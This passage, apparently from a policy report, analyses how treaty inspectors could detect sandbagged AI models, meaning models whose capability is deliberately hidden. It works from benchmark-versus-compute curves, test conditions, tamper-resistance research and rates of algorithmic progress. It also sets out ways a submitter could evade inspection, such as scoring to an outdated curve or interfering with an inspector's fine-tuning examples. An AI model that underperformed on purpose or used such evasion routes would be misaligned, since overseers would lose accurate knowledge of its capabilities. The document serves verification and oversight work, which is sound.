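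The evidence also comes from fewer independent training runs than there are models. Most leaderboard models are fine-tuned versions of a few dozen base models. In early 2025 alone, 197 of them came from Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuned versions are useful for learning what post-training can do with one base model, but much less useful for learning how scores differ between base models with different compute.

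### Why a flag needs a lower percentile

The boundary is fitted so that about 98 of every 100 honest models score at or below it. An inspector who flagged every submission below it would therefore flag nearly every honest model. The fitting method also gives very little weight to how far below the boundary a model scores, so the boundary contains almost no information about how weak an honest model can be.

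To flag a model, the inspector needs to know which scores are unusually low for honest models. The inspector could fit the same kind of curve to a low percentile, such as the 5th, so that about 5% of honest models would fall below it. The reference class matters more for this curve than for the boundary. The leaderboard contains many hobby projects, and including them would make the 5th percentile so low that a heavily sandbagged model from a national laboratory could pass. The inspector should instead use the main releases of developers with comparable resources, and test them with the same prompts and tools as the submission.

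The boundary is more useful after the inspector has fine-tuned the submission, because the inspector is then trying to get the best score from a known amount of compute, much as the strongest leaderboard entrants did. If a 10^24 FLOP submission still scores 35% on MMLU-Pro after several serious attempts, the attainable score of 56% is a fair comparison. Some allowance is still necessary, because the 98th percentile among 197 versions of one base model is roughly the fourth best, and an inspector who tries three recipes should not expect to match it.

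### The dispute over downstream prediction

Several researchers doubt that anyone can predict benchmark scores reliably from scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find where predictability is lost (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). For each question, they measured how closely models' results followed their training compute.

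"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" compares several ways to score multiple-choice answers. In its main example, a set of science questions, the first measure was the log probability that a model gave to the correct answer among all possible continuations. This had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when only the probability on the listed options counted, and it fell further when each answer was marked simply right or wrong. The correlation weakens because the later measures also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose that a larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, while a tempting wrong answer rises from 1% to 5%. The larger model does better on the first measure but gets the question wrong.

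An inspector who can read output probabilities could therefore score the log probability of correct answers. This follows compute more closely than accuracy does, although post-training disturbs that relationship, as it does for loss. The 40% figure describes single questions. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise, so a whole benchmark can be more predictable than most of its questions.

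In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to pre-training loss. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

They also found that small changes in the set-up could change the result. When they compared two training datasets on a reading-comprehension task, which one looked better depended on the text used to measure loss. Two research groups had both used ten of the same tasks, and their results showed different trends on three of them. Scores on one question-answering task improved steadily in one group's data but went up and down in the other's.

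The 39% figure depends partly on a strict definition. Lourie and colleagues count a task as predictable only if its scores are close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They class sigmoid-like jumps as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate from the flat part of the curve. An inspector can predict these scores more easily if the reference class already includes models on both sides of the jump. The researchers also acknowledge that their data came from two projects and that better methods may overcome the difficulties.

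Zhang and colleagues answer part of this criticism. Across thousands of models with very different post-training, the upper edge of the scores rose steadily with compute on six widely used benchmarks, and on four of them the curve remained usable in the next period. Base models' scores often fell as compute rose, so the irregularity that worries the sceptics also appears below the upper edge in this data.

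Their result does not show that an inspector can predict the score of one particular model. The 98th percentile can stay stable even if the scores below it are widely spread and the spread changes over time, and a flag depends on that spread. They also tested their curves only within the range of compute that both periods covered. Predicting the score of a submission larger than every model in the reference class would require extrapolation, and the warnings from Lourie and colleagues would apply in full. An inspector should at least check that honest models of about the submission's size follow the trend on each benchmark it plans to use.

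### Limits at the frontier

This check is hardest to carry out for the most capable models, where it would matter most to a treaty, because their developers rarely publish training compute. Ruan and colleagues could not fit compute-based curves to agent tests that included GPT-4 and Claude 2, because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute those models had used. The reference class therefore consists largely of smaller, open-weight models, plus a few large ones with estimated compute. An inspectorate could build a better reference class if its treaty required every party to declare the compute and scores of its leading models.

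Pre-training compute predicts scores less well for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, because their results depend heavily on reinforcement learning and on how long the tester lets them work. When Zhang and colleagues fitted scores against compute for frontier models from public trackers, scores on graduate-level science rose clearly with compute, but scores on two mathematics tests did not. One of the trackers was Thompson's site, so bad compute figures may have hidden a trend. But their leaderboard data also suggests that mathematics scores depend less on pre-training compute, since post-training raised scores most on mathematics and instruction following and much less on the other four benchmarks. A forecast from pre-training compute is probably more reliable on tests of knowledge. For mathematics, the inspector needs a reference class of reasoning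 models tested with the same limit on working.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Ho and colleagues note that most do so within years or even months. In an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues found that by the third period extra compute made little or no difference to the attainable score on every benchmark except MMLU.

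Saturation makes a shortfall hard to measure. At a slope of 0.789 logits per tenfold increase in compute, a hundredfold reduction lowers a score of 50% to 17%, which an inspector would easily notice, but lowers a score of 98% only to 91%. Near the top of the scale, a tenfold difference in compute changes the score by only two or three points, and a handful of faulty questions or badly formatted answers could account for a gap that small.

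If the inspector switches to a harder benchmark, few models will have done well on it yet. Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. An inspector who overestimates difficulty will expect too low a score, which gives the submitter room to hide capability. The most useful benchmarks have an expected score somewhere in the middle of the range and a reference class with models that score above and below it. The inspector will have to replace these benchmarks regularly and retest the reference class each time.

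## Measuring the submission at its best, and what hardening does to the measurement

The expected score comes from tests of honest models, so the inspector has to test the submission in the same way, with the same prompts, tools, token budget, number of attempts, grading and amount of post-training. If the reference models had a code interpreter and the submission did not, the submission could score lower than expected even though its owner had done nothing to weaken it.

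A mismatch can also hide a shortfall. Suppose the inspector suspects that a submission is concealing its knowledge of virology, and fine-tunes it on thousands of virology papers before the test. The score may reach the expected level because the model learned the subject from those papers. To tell whether the fine-tuning taught the model virology or drew out what it already knew, the inspector would have to fine-tune some reference models on the same papers for the same number of steps and compare the results.

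### How much test conditions change a score

A token budget is the number of tokens a model may read and write before the tester stops it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models larger budgets than testers usually allow. They also let the models submit an answer, reconsider and submit another. The table shows the average gains in percentage points.

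| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
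| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice. The gains from larger budgets on the first two benchmarks also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

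These effects are large when converted to training compute. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. When they could resubmit without feedback, they eventually answered about 33% of the questions correctly, a gain equivalent to about four times as much training compute at the slope used in earlier sections (0.789 logits per tenfold increase in compute). When the tester also told the models whether each answer was correct, they reached about 50%, equivalent to about 26 times as much compute. (These percentages and factors are this section's calculations from the published gains.) Some of this improvement comes from extra guessing, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any answer was correct. But an inspector who allowed the submitted model one answer, and compared it with reference models that had many, could find a large shortfall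 in an honest model.

Newer models also tend to make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. Testing on a small budget therefore hides part of the difference between a strong model and a mediocre one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets. An inspector who did this could see whether the submission stops improving at budgets where the reference models still improve, although an honestly submitted model built with older methods might also stop early.

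A scaffold is the program that connects a model to its tools, manages its memory and collects its answers. McFadyen and colleagues used a single, deliberately simple scaffold throughout, so their figures do not show how much a better one would add. They also tested only samples of up to 100 tasks from most benchmarks, and warn that their scores are not comparable with published ones. For the same reason, an inspector can't safely take reference scores from company announcements or public leaderboards, and has to retest the reference models itself.

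Fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's general score. In *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning a hardened version of Llama 2 7B on harmful requests and answers raised its average score on four general tests from 45% to 54%. In *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuning that made Qwen3-8B comply most with harmful requests cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. An inspector should therefore save copies of the submission at intervals during fine-tuning, test each copy and keep the best score, and do the same for the reference models.

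### What each kind of access allows

An inspector who can only send queries can still improve the prompts, show the model worked examples, supply tools and raise the token budget. But queries are a poor way to tell whether a model lacks some knowledge or has it and does not use it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had never seen certain biology texts with models that had the same knowledge blocked after training. With prompts alone, including ones designed to break through safeguards, the two kinds of model performed about equally badly overall. After some fine-tuning on general text unrelated to biology, the blocked models quickly recovered their knowledge, while the models that had never learned it did not improve.

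Some developers will fine-tune a model on examples a customer uploads, without showing the customer the weights. An inspector could use such a service to try the few-demonstration test that worked on the sandbagging models built by Taylor and colleagues, but the submitter would still control the training. Zloczower and colleagues describe a published defence called Antibody that changes how much each example counts during a customer's fine-tuning. A submitter could quietly do the same to the inspector's examples. The inspector could test the service by teaching the model something harmless, but a submitter who interfered only with virology examples would pass that test.

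An inspector with the weights can run its own training for as long as it likes, measure loss, and examine or alter the model's internal activity. This matters because different methods work on different models. Hossain and colleagues tried nine types of tampering on each of 21 models, with about 40 combinations of settings for each type. The most effective type overall worked best on only 14 of the models, so an inspector who tried one recipe could easily miss the one that works. A sealed computing environment of the kind Scher and Thiergart propose might allow such work without letting the inspector copy the model, if both parties approved the training code in advance.

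### What hardening changes in a model

Developers have three main ways to make a capability hard to bring out or restore. They can keep the relevant text out of the training data, suppress the capability after training, or train the model to withstand later fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed account of data filtering. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Each run used about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, including calculations repeated to save memory. One model received unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list of specialist biology terms. The researchers removed all the flagged documents in some runs, and in others only those that a small language model classified as relevant to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents from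 the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage.

The researchers replaced the lost tokens by repeating some of the remaining text. All the models therefore had the same number of parameters, training tokens and FLOP, so score forecasts based on these figures would be the same for all of them. On four general tests, the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%, and four filtered models averaged between 55.5% and 57.9%. On biology questions where the models could not compare the answer options, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored 24% to 27%, about the same as guessing.

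O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers, in about 10,000 steps. They report that the models resisted the fine-tuning throughout, and estimate that earlier defences applied after training could withstand less than a tenth as much.

It is still a small amount of training, about 0.04% of the compute of the original run, and took about 17 hours on two chips. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier sections on the same number of tokens would take about 500 chip-hours at the same 40% utilisation. (The 0.04% and the 500 chip-hours are this section's calculations.) A state could do far more training. Suitable text may be harder to find, since the collection of datasets and tests that supplied the biology papers cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has shown whether a filtered model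 with 400 billion parameters would resist as well as a small one.

An inspector can also test whether a filtered model can use the facts it lacks when the prompt supplies them. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Combining fine-tuning with supplied passages defeated every defence in the study, including filtering together with suppression after training.

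To deceive an inspector by handing over a filtered model while keeping a capable one, a submitter would have to train both from scratch. The second run would use about as many chip-hours as the first, and the inspector might detect it from the records discussed earlier.

Unlearning takes less compute because it starts from a finished model. The developer trains the model to give a low probability to answers in the unwanted subject and to keep its other answers close to what they were. Much of the underlying knowledge can remain in the parameters. Circuit breaking, the method O'Brien and colleagues used to block biology knowledge, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It had little effect on general scores, and unlike filtering, it stopped the model from using facts supplied in the prompt. But further training on unrelated text undid it.

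*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why later training works so well. Unlearning makes unwanted answers less likely, but usually does nothing to limit how strongly new examples can change the parameters. The researchers applied four unlearning methods to a small Qwen model, keeping at least 95% of its general performance, and then fine-tuned it on facts about a set of authors. Fine-tuning raised a measure of how readily the model reproduced those facts from 0.112 to 0.326 after one unlearning method and from 0.032 to 0.257 after another. The original model had never learned these facts, and the researchers tested recall of the same facts they had used for fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a subject after unlearning, but doesn't test whether it can recover old knowledge.

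Tamper-resistant training is meant to control the effects of later training by someone else. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen defences and grouped them by two aims. Anchoring defences are meant to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective. For example, TAR simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. Booster penalises the progress that a simulated harmful training step would make, and VAA trains the model so that its refusals survive small changes in the parameters. Self-destruction defences let harmful fine-tuning succeed but make the model lose general ability as a result, so the attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but is no longer useful.

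An inspector who fine-tuned a self-destructing submission could see its scores collapse across unrelated subjects. Ordinary models can collapse too, as Qwen3-8B did, so a collapse alone is weak evidence that the submission was built to self-destruct. The inspector would need to put an unhardened model of similar size through the same training and check whether its scores fall less.

### How long the protection lasts

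Most tests of tamper-resistant training measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Their results apply only partly to a submission that hides an ability, because a refusal is easy to see, and removing it may be easier than restoring deleted knowledge.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (no use to the person asking) to 1 (fully useful). They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score, because a model that has lost its general ability is little help to an attacker. For every model, at least one of the nine types of tampering produced a score above 0.74. Hardening with TAR lowered the highest score only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.76. In smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters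 were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter counterparts.

The developers of these defences had often reported much better results. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of defences that were reported to withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but withstood only several hundred when other researchers tested them. One reason is that the developers chose the attack, including how long it lasted. Zloczower and colleagues used the same attack but trained for longer. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each hardened model at three learning rates, which set how far each step changes the parameters. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it started. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the hardened models finished with harmfulness scores of 0.515 to 0.527, against 0.528 for the unhardened model.

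Fine-tuning is not always necessary. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two defences built to withstand fine-tuning and found that simpler methods raised the success rate of harmful requests from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

These results are encouraging for an inspector who has the weights. A submitter who hardens a finished model with a published method can slow the inspection, but sustained work with several methods would probably overcome the hardening. The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model whose harmfulness score stayed at or below 0.069 in all three runs. However, the attack lasted only three passes through 9,000 examples, and Zloczower and colleagues say they do not know whether VAA would withstand a longer one. A state could also have better methods than the published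 ones, and an inspector would have no independent tests of them.

### What hardening costs in general ability

VAA succeeded on Zephyr, but it lowered the model's average on general tests from 66% to 43% before any attack. A drop that large would show up in a comparison with training compute. The table converts this drop and several others into compute-equivalent shortfalls, again using the slope of 0.789 logits. CRL is a method related to circuit breaking. The last column is this section's calculation, and its factors are rough because the slope comes from other models and lucky guesses are ignored.

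| Hardening method | General test | Score without hardening | Score with hardening | Compute-equivalent shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | MMLU-Pro | 45% | About 45% | About 1 (no shortfall) |
| Data filtering (lowest of four models) | MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 1.2 |
| Booster, tuned settings | MMLU-Pro | 45% | 37% | 2.6 |
| Booster, original settings | MMLU-Pro | 45% | 31% | 5.8 |
| TAR | MMLU-Pro | 45% | 24% | 16 |
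| VAA on Zephyr | Average of four tests | 66% | 43% | 18 |

The TAR figure depends on how the tester marks the answers. Hossain and colleagues first measured 18%, which would make the shortfall about 47. They then noticed that 22% of the model's responses lacked the required option letter, so the marking program had counted them as wrong. When another language model marked the responses by their content, the score rose to 24%, which means the first marking method alone had nearly tripled the shortfall.

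Some of the losses come from poor settings rather than from the defence itself. With their original settings, two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama 3 8B models from about 40% to 8%. But when Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the model on CTRL's data mix without the defence, the score was just as bad. An honest developer could produce the same shortfall by mistake. A determined submitter, however, can search for better settings. Tuning reduced the loss of general ability in five of the six cases that Hossain and colleagues tried, and with Booster it cut the loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14 points to 8.

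A drop of 8 points is hard to distinguish from ordinary error, because it corresponds to a factor of 2.6 in compute and estimates of an honest developer's training compute can be wrong by a factor of two. If the reference models could resubmit answers on Humanity's Last Exam and the submitted model could not, the apparent shortfall would be larger than that, even without feedback. The losses from TAR and VAA are large enough that an inspector might notice them, provided the test conditions match closely.

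CRL and data filtering leave the overall score close to the forecast, so comparing that score with training compute cannot reveal either. CRL is less of a concern for an inspector with the weights, because it gave almost no protection against deliberate tampering in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Data filtering reduces general ability only slightly more than CRL does, and it lasts much longer. To detect it, the inspector would have to test the filtered subject separately and compare the result with the model's scores in other subjects.

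## How far honest models fall below prediction, and how algorithmic progress moves it

Honest models also score below the forecast, sometimes by a wide margin. The forecast goes out of date as developers learn to get more capability from the same compute.

Mertens and colleagues, whose slope appeared in earlier sections, provide the best public evidence on how much honest models vary. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related their MMLU-Pro scores to training compute with the equation

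logit(score) = a + b × log10(C) + period + developer + residual

The score is the share of correct answers, corrected for guessing. The period term is a constant for each of three release periods and captures improvements that all developers shared. The developer term is a constant for each of ten well-known developers, such as OpenAI and Meta, and for each of three groups covering everybody else. The residual is the part of the score that compute, release period and developer don't explain.

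The slope b is 0.789 with a standard error of 0.192, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2. The whole equation explains 52.6% of the variation in logit scores, and compute alone explains 32%. Almost half of the variation therefore remains unexplained even when an inspector knows a model's compute, release period and developer.

Dividing a constant by the slope and raising ten to the result converts it to a factor of compute. Microsoft's constant is 1.407, and 10^(1.407/0.789) is about 60, so a typical small developer would need about 60 times as much compute to match a Microsoft model. Nvidia's factor is about the same, and DeepSeek's, at 2.3, is the lowest of the ten. Microsoft's advantage may partly reflect compute that the equation leaves out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions the Phi series, Microsoft's small models, as an example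 of how much synthetic data can improve a model, and the 6ND formula ignores the compute spent on generating that data.

Models from one developer differ widely too, though none of the ten main developers had a reason to look weak. Among these developers, a model at the 10th percentile of the residuals would need 41 times as much compute to match a model at the 90th percentile. In mathematics (MATH Level 5), the gap is 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialisation and differences in fine-tuning may explain this variation.

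### From a 41-fold gap to a standard deviation

The 41-fold gap is easier to use as a standard deviation in orders of magnitude. Since log10(41) is 1.61, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.61 orders of magnitude apart. In a normal distribution they lie 2.56 standard deviations apart. One standard deviation is therefore 1.61 / 2.56 = 0.63 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.3 in compute. For MATH Level 5, the same calculation gives 0.89. (These conversions, and the others in this section unless a source is named for them, are this section's own.)

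With a standard deviation of 0.63, one honest model in ten would have a compute-equivalent shortfall of 6.4 or more. If the expected score is 70%, that model would score about 55% or less.

This spread applies to a developer whose usual efficiency the inspector already knows. A laboratory that nobody has tested before could be as efficient as Microsoft or as inefficient as DeepSeek appears to be. Across the ten developers, the constants have a standard deviation of about 0.46 orders of magnitude. The variances of independent sources add, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.63² + 0.46²), or about 0.78. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles then grows from 41-fold to about 100-fold, and one honest model in ten would fall short by a factor of ten or more. This probably overstates the spread somewhat, because some of the constants are poorly measured; OpenAI's, for example, is 0.805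 with a standard error of 0.692.

The calculation also assumes that the residuals follow a normal distribution. In the treaty example at the start, the submission fell short by a factor of 100, or 3.2 standard deviations of 0.63 orders of magnitude each. Under a normal distribution, about one honest model in 1,400 would do that badly. But the 10th and 90th percentiles give little information about such extreme cases, so the real proportion could be much higher.

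Ho and colleagues tested whether the residuals from their capability estimates were normally distributed. They found no significant departure with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but did with three others. There are also practical reasons to expect more very bad models than a normal curve implies. A serious software fault can lower a model's performance far more than good luck can raise it. Developers also tend not to publish their failures, so the worst honest models are probably missing from public data. If a treaty required developers to submit every large model, the inspector would see those failures.

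Some of the 41-fold gap, however, must come from wrong compute figures, including the outside estimates for closed models. An inspectorate with verified figures should therefore find a narrower spread in its own reference class.

### Large models and reasoning models

The slope of 0.789 is an average over models of very different sizes. When Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median compute, the slope was 1.096 for the smaller half and 0.467 for the larger half.

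The flatter slope for large models makes the check less sensitive where a treaty would need it most. At the average slope of 0.789, a model that performs as if it had a hundredth of its compute drops from 70% to about 33%. At the large-model slope of 0.467, it drops only to about 48%. The flatter slope also means that the same drop in score translates into a larger shortfall in compute. A score that is one logit too low corresponds to a 19-fold shortfall at the average slope and a shortfall of about 140-fold at the large-model slope.

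The inspector therefore has to use the same slope to convert the shortfall and the residual spread. If it converted a large model's shortfall with a slope of 0.467 and compared the result with the 41-fold gap, which Mertens and colleagues calculated with a slope of 0.789, an ordinary honest model could look exceptional. They do not report a separate residual spread for large models, so the inspector would have to estimate one.

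Reasoning models are another gap in the evidence. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them because their data did not include the compute these models use while working out an answer. Epoch AI notes that training for reasoning is now standard among leading models, and too few developers publish their post-training compute to estimate a trend. The 0.63 figure therefore describes an older kind of model than most inspectors would receive. The spread for reasoning models could well be wider, because they involve more choices about training and test-time effort, and honest developers can choose differently.

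### Honest models that used more compute than their rivals

Public comparisons of individual models show how far an honest model can fall below prediction, but they rarely establish why. In the clearest case, DeepMind's Gopher scored below Chinchilla on about the same compute because DeepMind had made Gopher too large for its training data.

xAI's Grok 4 is a more recent example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later, and Ho and colleagues report that GPT-5 performed similarly to Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had used their compute differently, and xAI had used an unusually large amount on post-training, so the gap doesn't show that algorithms improved fivefold in a month.

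Grok 3 is a similar case. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compares it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a week later. Both models scored in the same band of an index that averages ten benchmarks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet used roughly a tenth of the compute, according to a rather uncertain estimate. A commenter on the analysis wrote that xAI, Grok's developer, was widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. The commenter put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the same group, but the analysis's author replied that this model looked close to the trend.

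These comparisons are each with one especially efficient rival, so they overstate how far the model fell below a typical honest model. They still show that a well-funded company trying to build the best model it can may need five or ten times as much compute as a competitor. GPT-4.5 seemed to fall even further short, but much of its deficit probably came from a bad compute figure, as explained earlier.

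DeepSeek's low efficiency may have a similar cause. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for V3.2-Exp, a later version of the model. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the higher figure probably counts all of its parameters instead of only the active ones. If so, the regression overpredicts the performance of DeepSeek's models, which makes them look inefficient. An inspector who estimates a developer's usual efficiency from its past models should first recalculate their compute with the same rule used for the submission.

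### How quickly the forecast goes out of date

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would have needed three times as much a year earlier.

The most widely cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is about a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which most authors round to threefold.

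Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year if progress was steady.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 work on combining benchmarks gives a central estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year. MIRI's analysis gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the results. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score fell by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of their three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 19 months apart, which averages to about 3.5-fold a year.

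| Source | Period | Fixed level of performance | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's prediction loss | About 2.5-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Prediction loss | About 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro score, average over models | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Combined score on many benchmarks | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
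| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Index score, cheapest model to reach it | 16-fold to 60-fold |

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things as progress. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while MIRI's figures include better post-training and distillation. Distillation seems to save a lot of compute when the count excludes the larger model's compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and needed only 3% of the teacher's training compute.

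The estimated rate of progress also depends on how models are chosen. For each level of its index, MIRI's analysis takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fits a line through them. This measures catch-up progress, or how soon a developer can use less compute to repeat what another has already done. Because the method selects the models that used the least compute, it also selects models with underestimated compute. Two wrong entries in Epoch AI's database pushed an early version of the result to about 200-fold a year. In the final version, the rate ranges from twofold at one level to about 30,000-fold at another.

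The analysis's author removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B after a commenter objected that they were distorting the results. Removing them lowered the weighted average from about 60-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The commenter still considered the method unreliable but, when asked, predicted that the compute needed to match a leading efficient model would fall about 13-fold in a year. MIRI gives an overall estimate of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

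Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on how steeply capability rises with compute. They measured this slope within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, where the recipe stayed the same and only the size changed. They then attributed any improvement that extra compute did not explain to better methods, so a flatter slope produces a higher estimate. The Llama 2 slope gave an estimate of fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 slope gave twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not say why the slopes differed. When they estimated one slope from all models with known compute, they got about 3.5-fold a year by one measure and 2.7-fold by another. They warn that this approach is biased towards low rates, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

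Annual averages also hide uneven progress. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, the constant is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last. All of the 7.5-fold gain therefore came between the first and second periods. An inspector who assumed steady growth would have been wrong in both intervals.

An inspector needs to know the rate at which a typical honest developer improves on the chosen benchmark. Of these studies, the one by Mertens and colleagues comes closest to measuring that, since it uses benchmark scores and averages over many models. Threefold to sixfold a year is a reasonable working range for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models may have improved faster. Epoch AI's author, who wanted to include all post-training, guessed 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Policy work reflects this uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)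 gives twofold to sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, uses threefold to 60-fold.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

A single annual rate of algorithmic progress assumes that new methods help small and large models equally. On a graph of performance against log compute, the line would then move sideways without changing slope. If the line becomes steeper instead, large models gain more than small ones.

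In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence of steepening. They removed recent improvements from a small modern transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested cut it by a factor of only 7.9, including the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network.

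They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Nearly all of it came from the transformer and from a better balance between parameters and training tokens. The 2024 study by Ho and others had attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer.

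The extension to 10^22 FLOP starts from experiments whose largest transformers had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the conclusions rest on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. It also doubts that changes in architecture and training can explain all the measured progress, and thinks better data accounts for much of it. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

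The regression by Mertens and colleagues points weakly in the same direction. When they let the slope differ between periods, it rose from 0.642 in the first to about 0.80 in the last, but the change was not statistically significant. They also report separate results for the larger and smaller halves of the models from major developers. Converted into compute, the gain between the first and last periods is about 50-fold for the larger models and less than twofold for the smaller ones. These factors are very rough, because each half contains only 61 models and the estimate for the smaller models is indistinguishable from no gain.

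An inspector should therefore measure progress from recent models, and on models close to the submission's size wherever enough of them exist. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but stays at a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. Since no current submitter is likely to use an LSTM, a rate that includes the switch away from LSTMs could make the inspector expect too much.

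### What an old curve hides

Suppose the inspector's curve describes models from 18 months ago and predicts a score of 70% for the submission's compute. If efficiency has tripled each year since then, a model trained today does as well as an older model trained with 3^1.5, or about 5.2, times as much compute. An honest submission would score about 80%. A dishonest submitter can train the model to score 70%, and the inspector will find no shortfall, even though the submitter has hidden the equivalent of about a fivefold increase in training compute.

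If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the hidden factor is 6^1.5, or about 15, and the submitter can lower the score from about 85% to 70% unnoticed. The table shows how much suppression a submitter could hide under different curves.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Curve 6 months old | Curve 12 months old | Curve 18 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 5-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.4-fold | 6-fold | 15-fold |
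| 20-fold | 4.5-fold | 20-fold | 89-fold |

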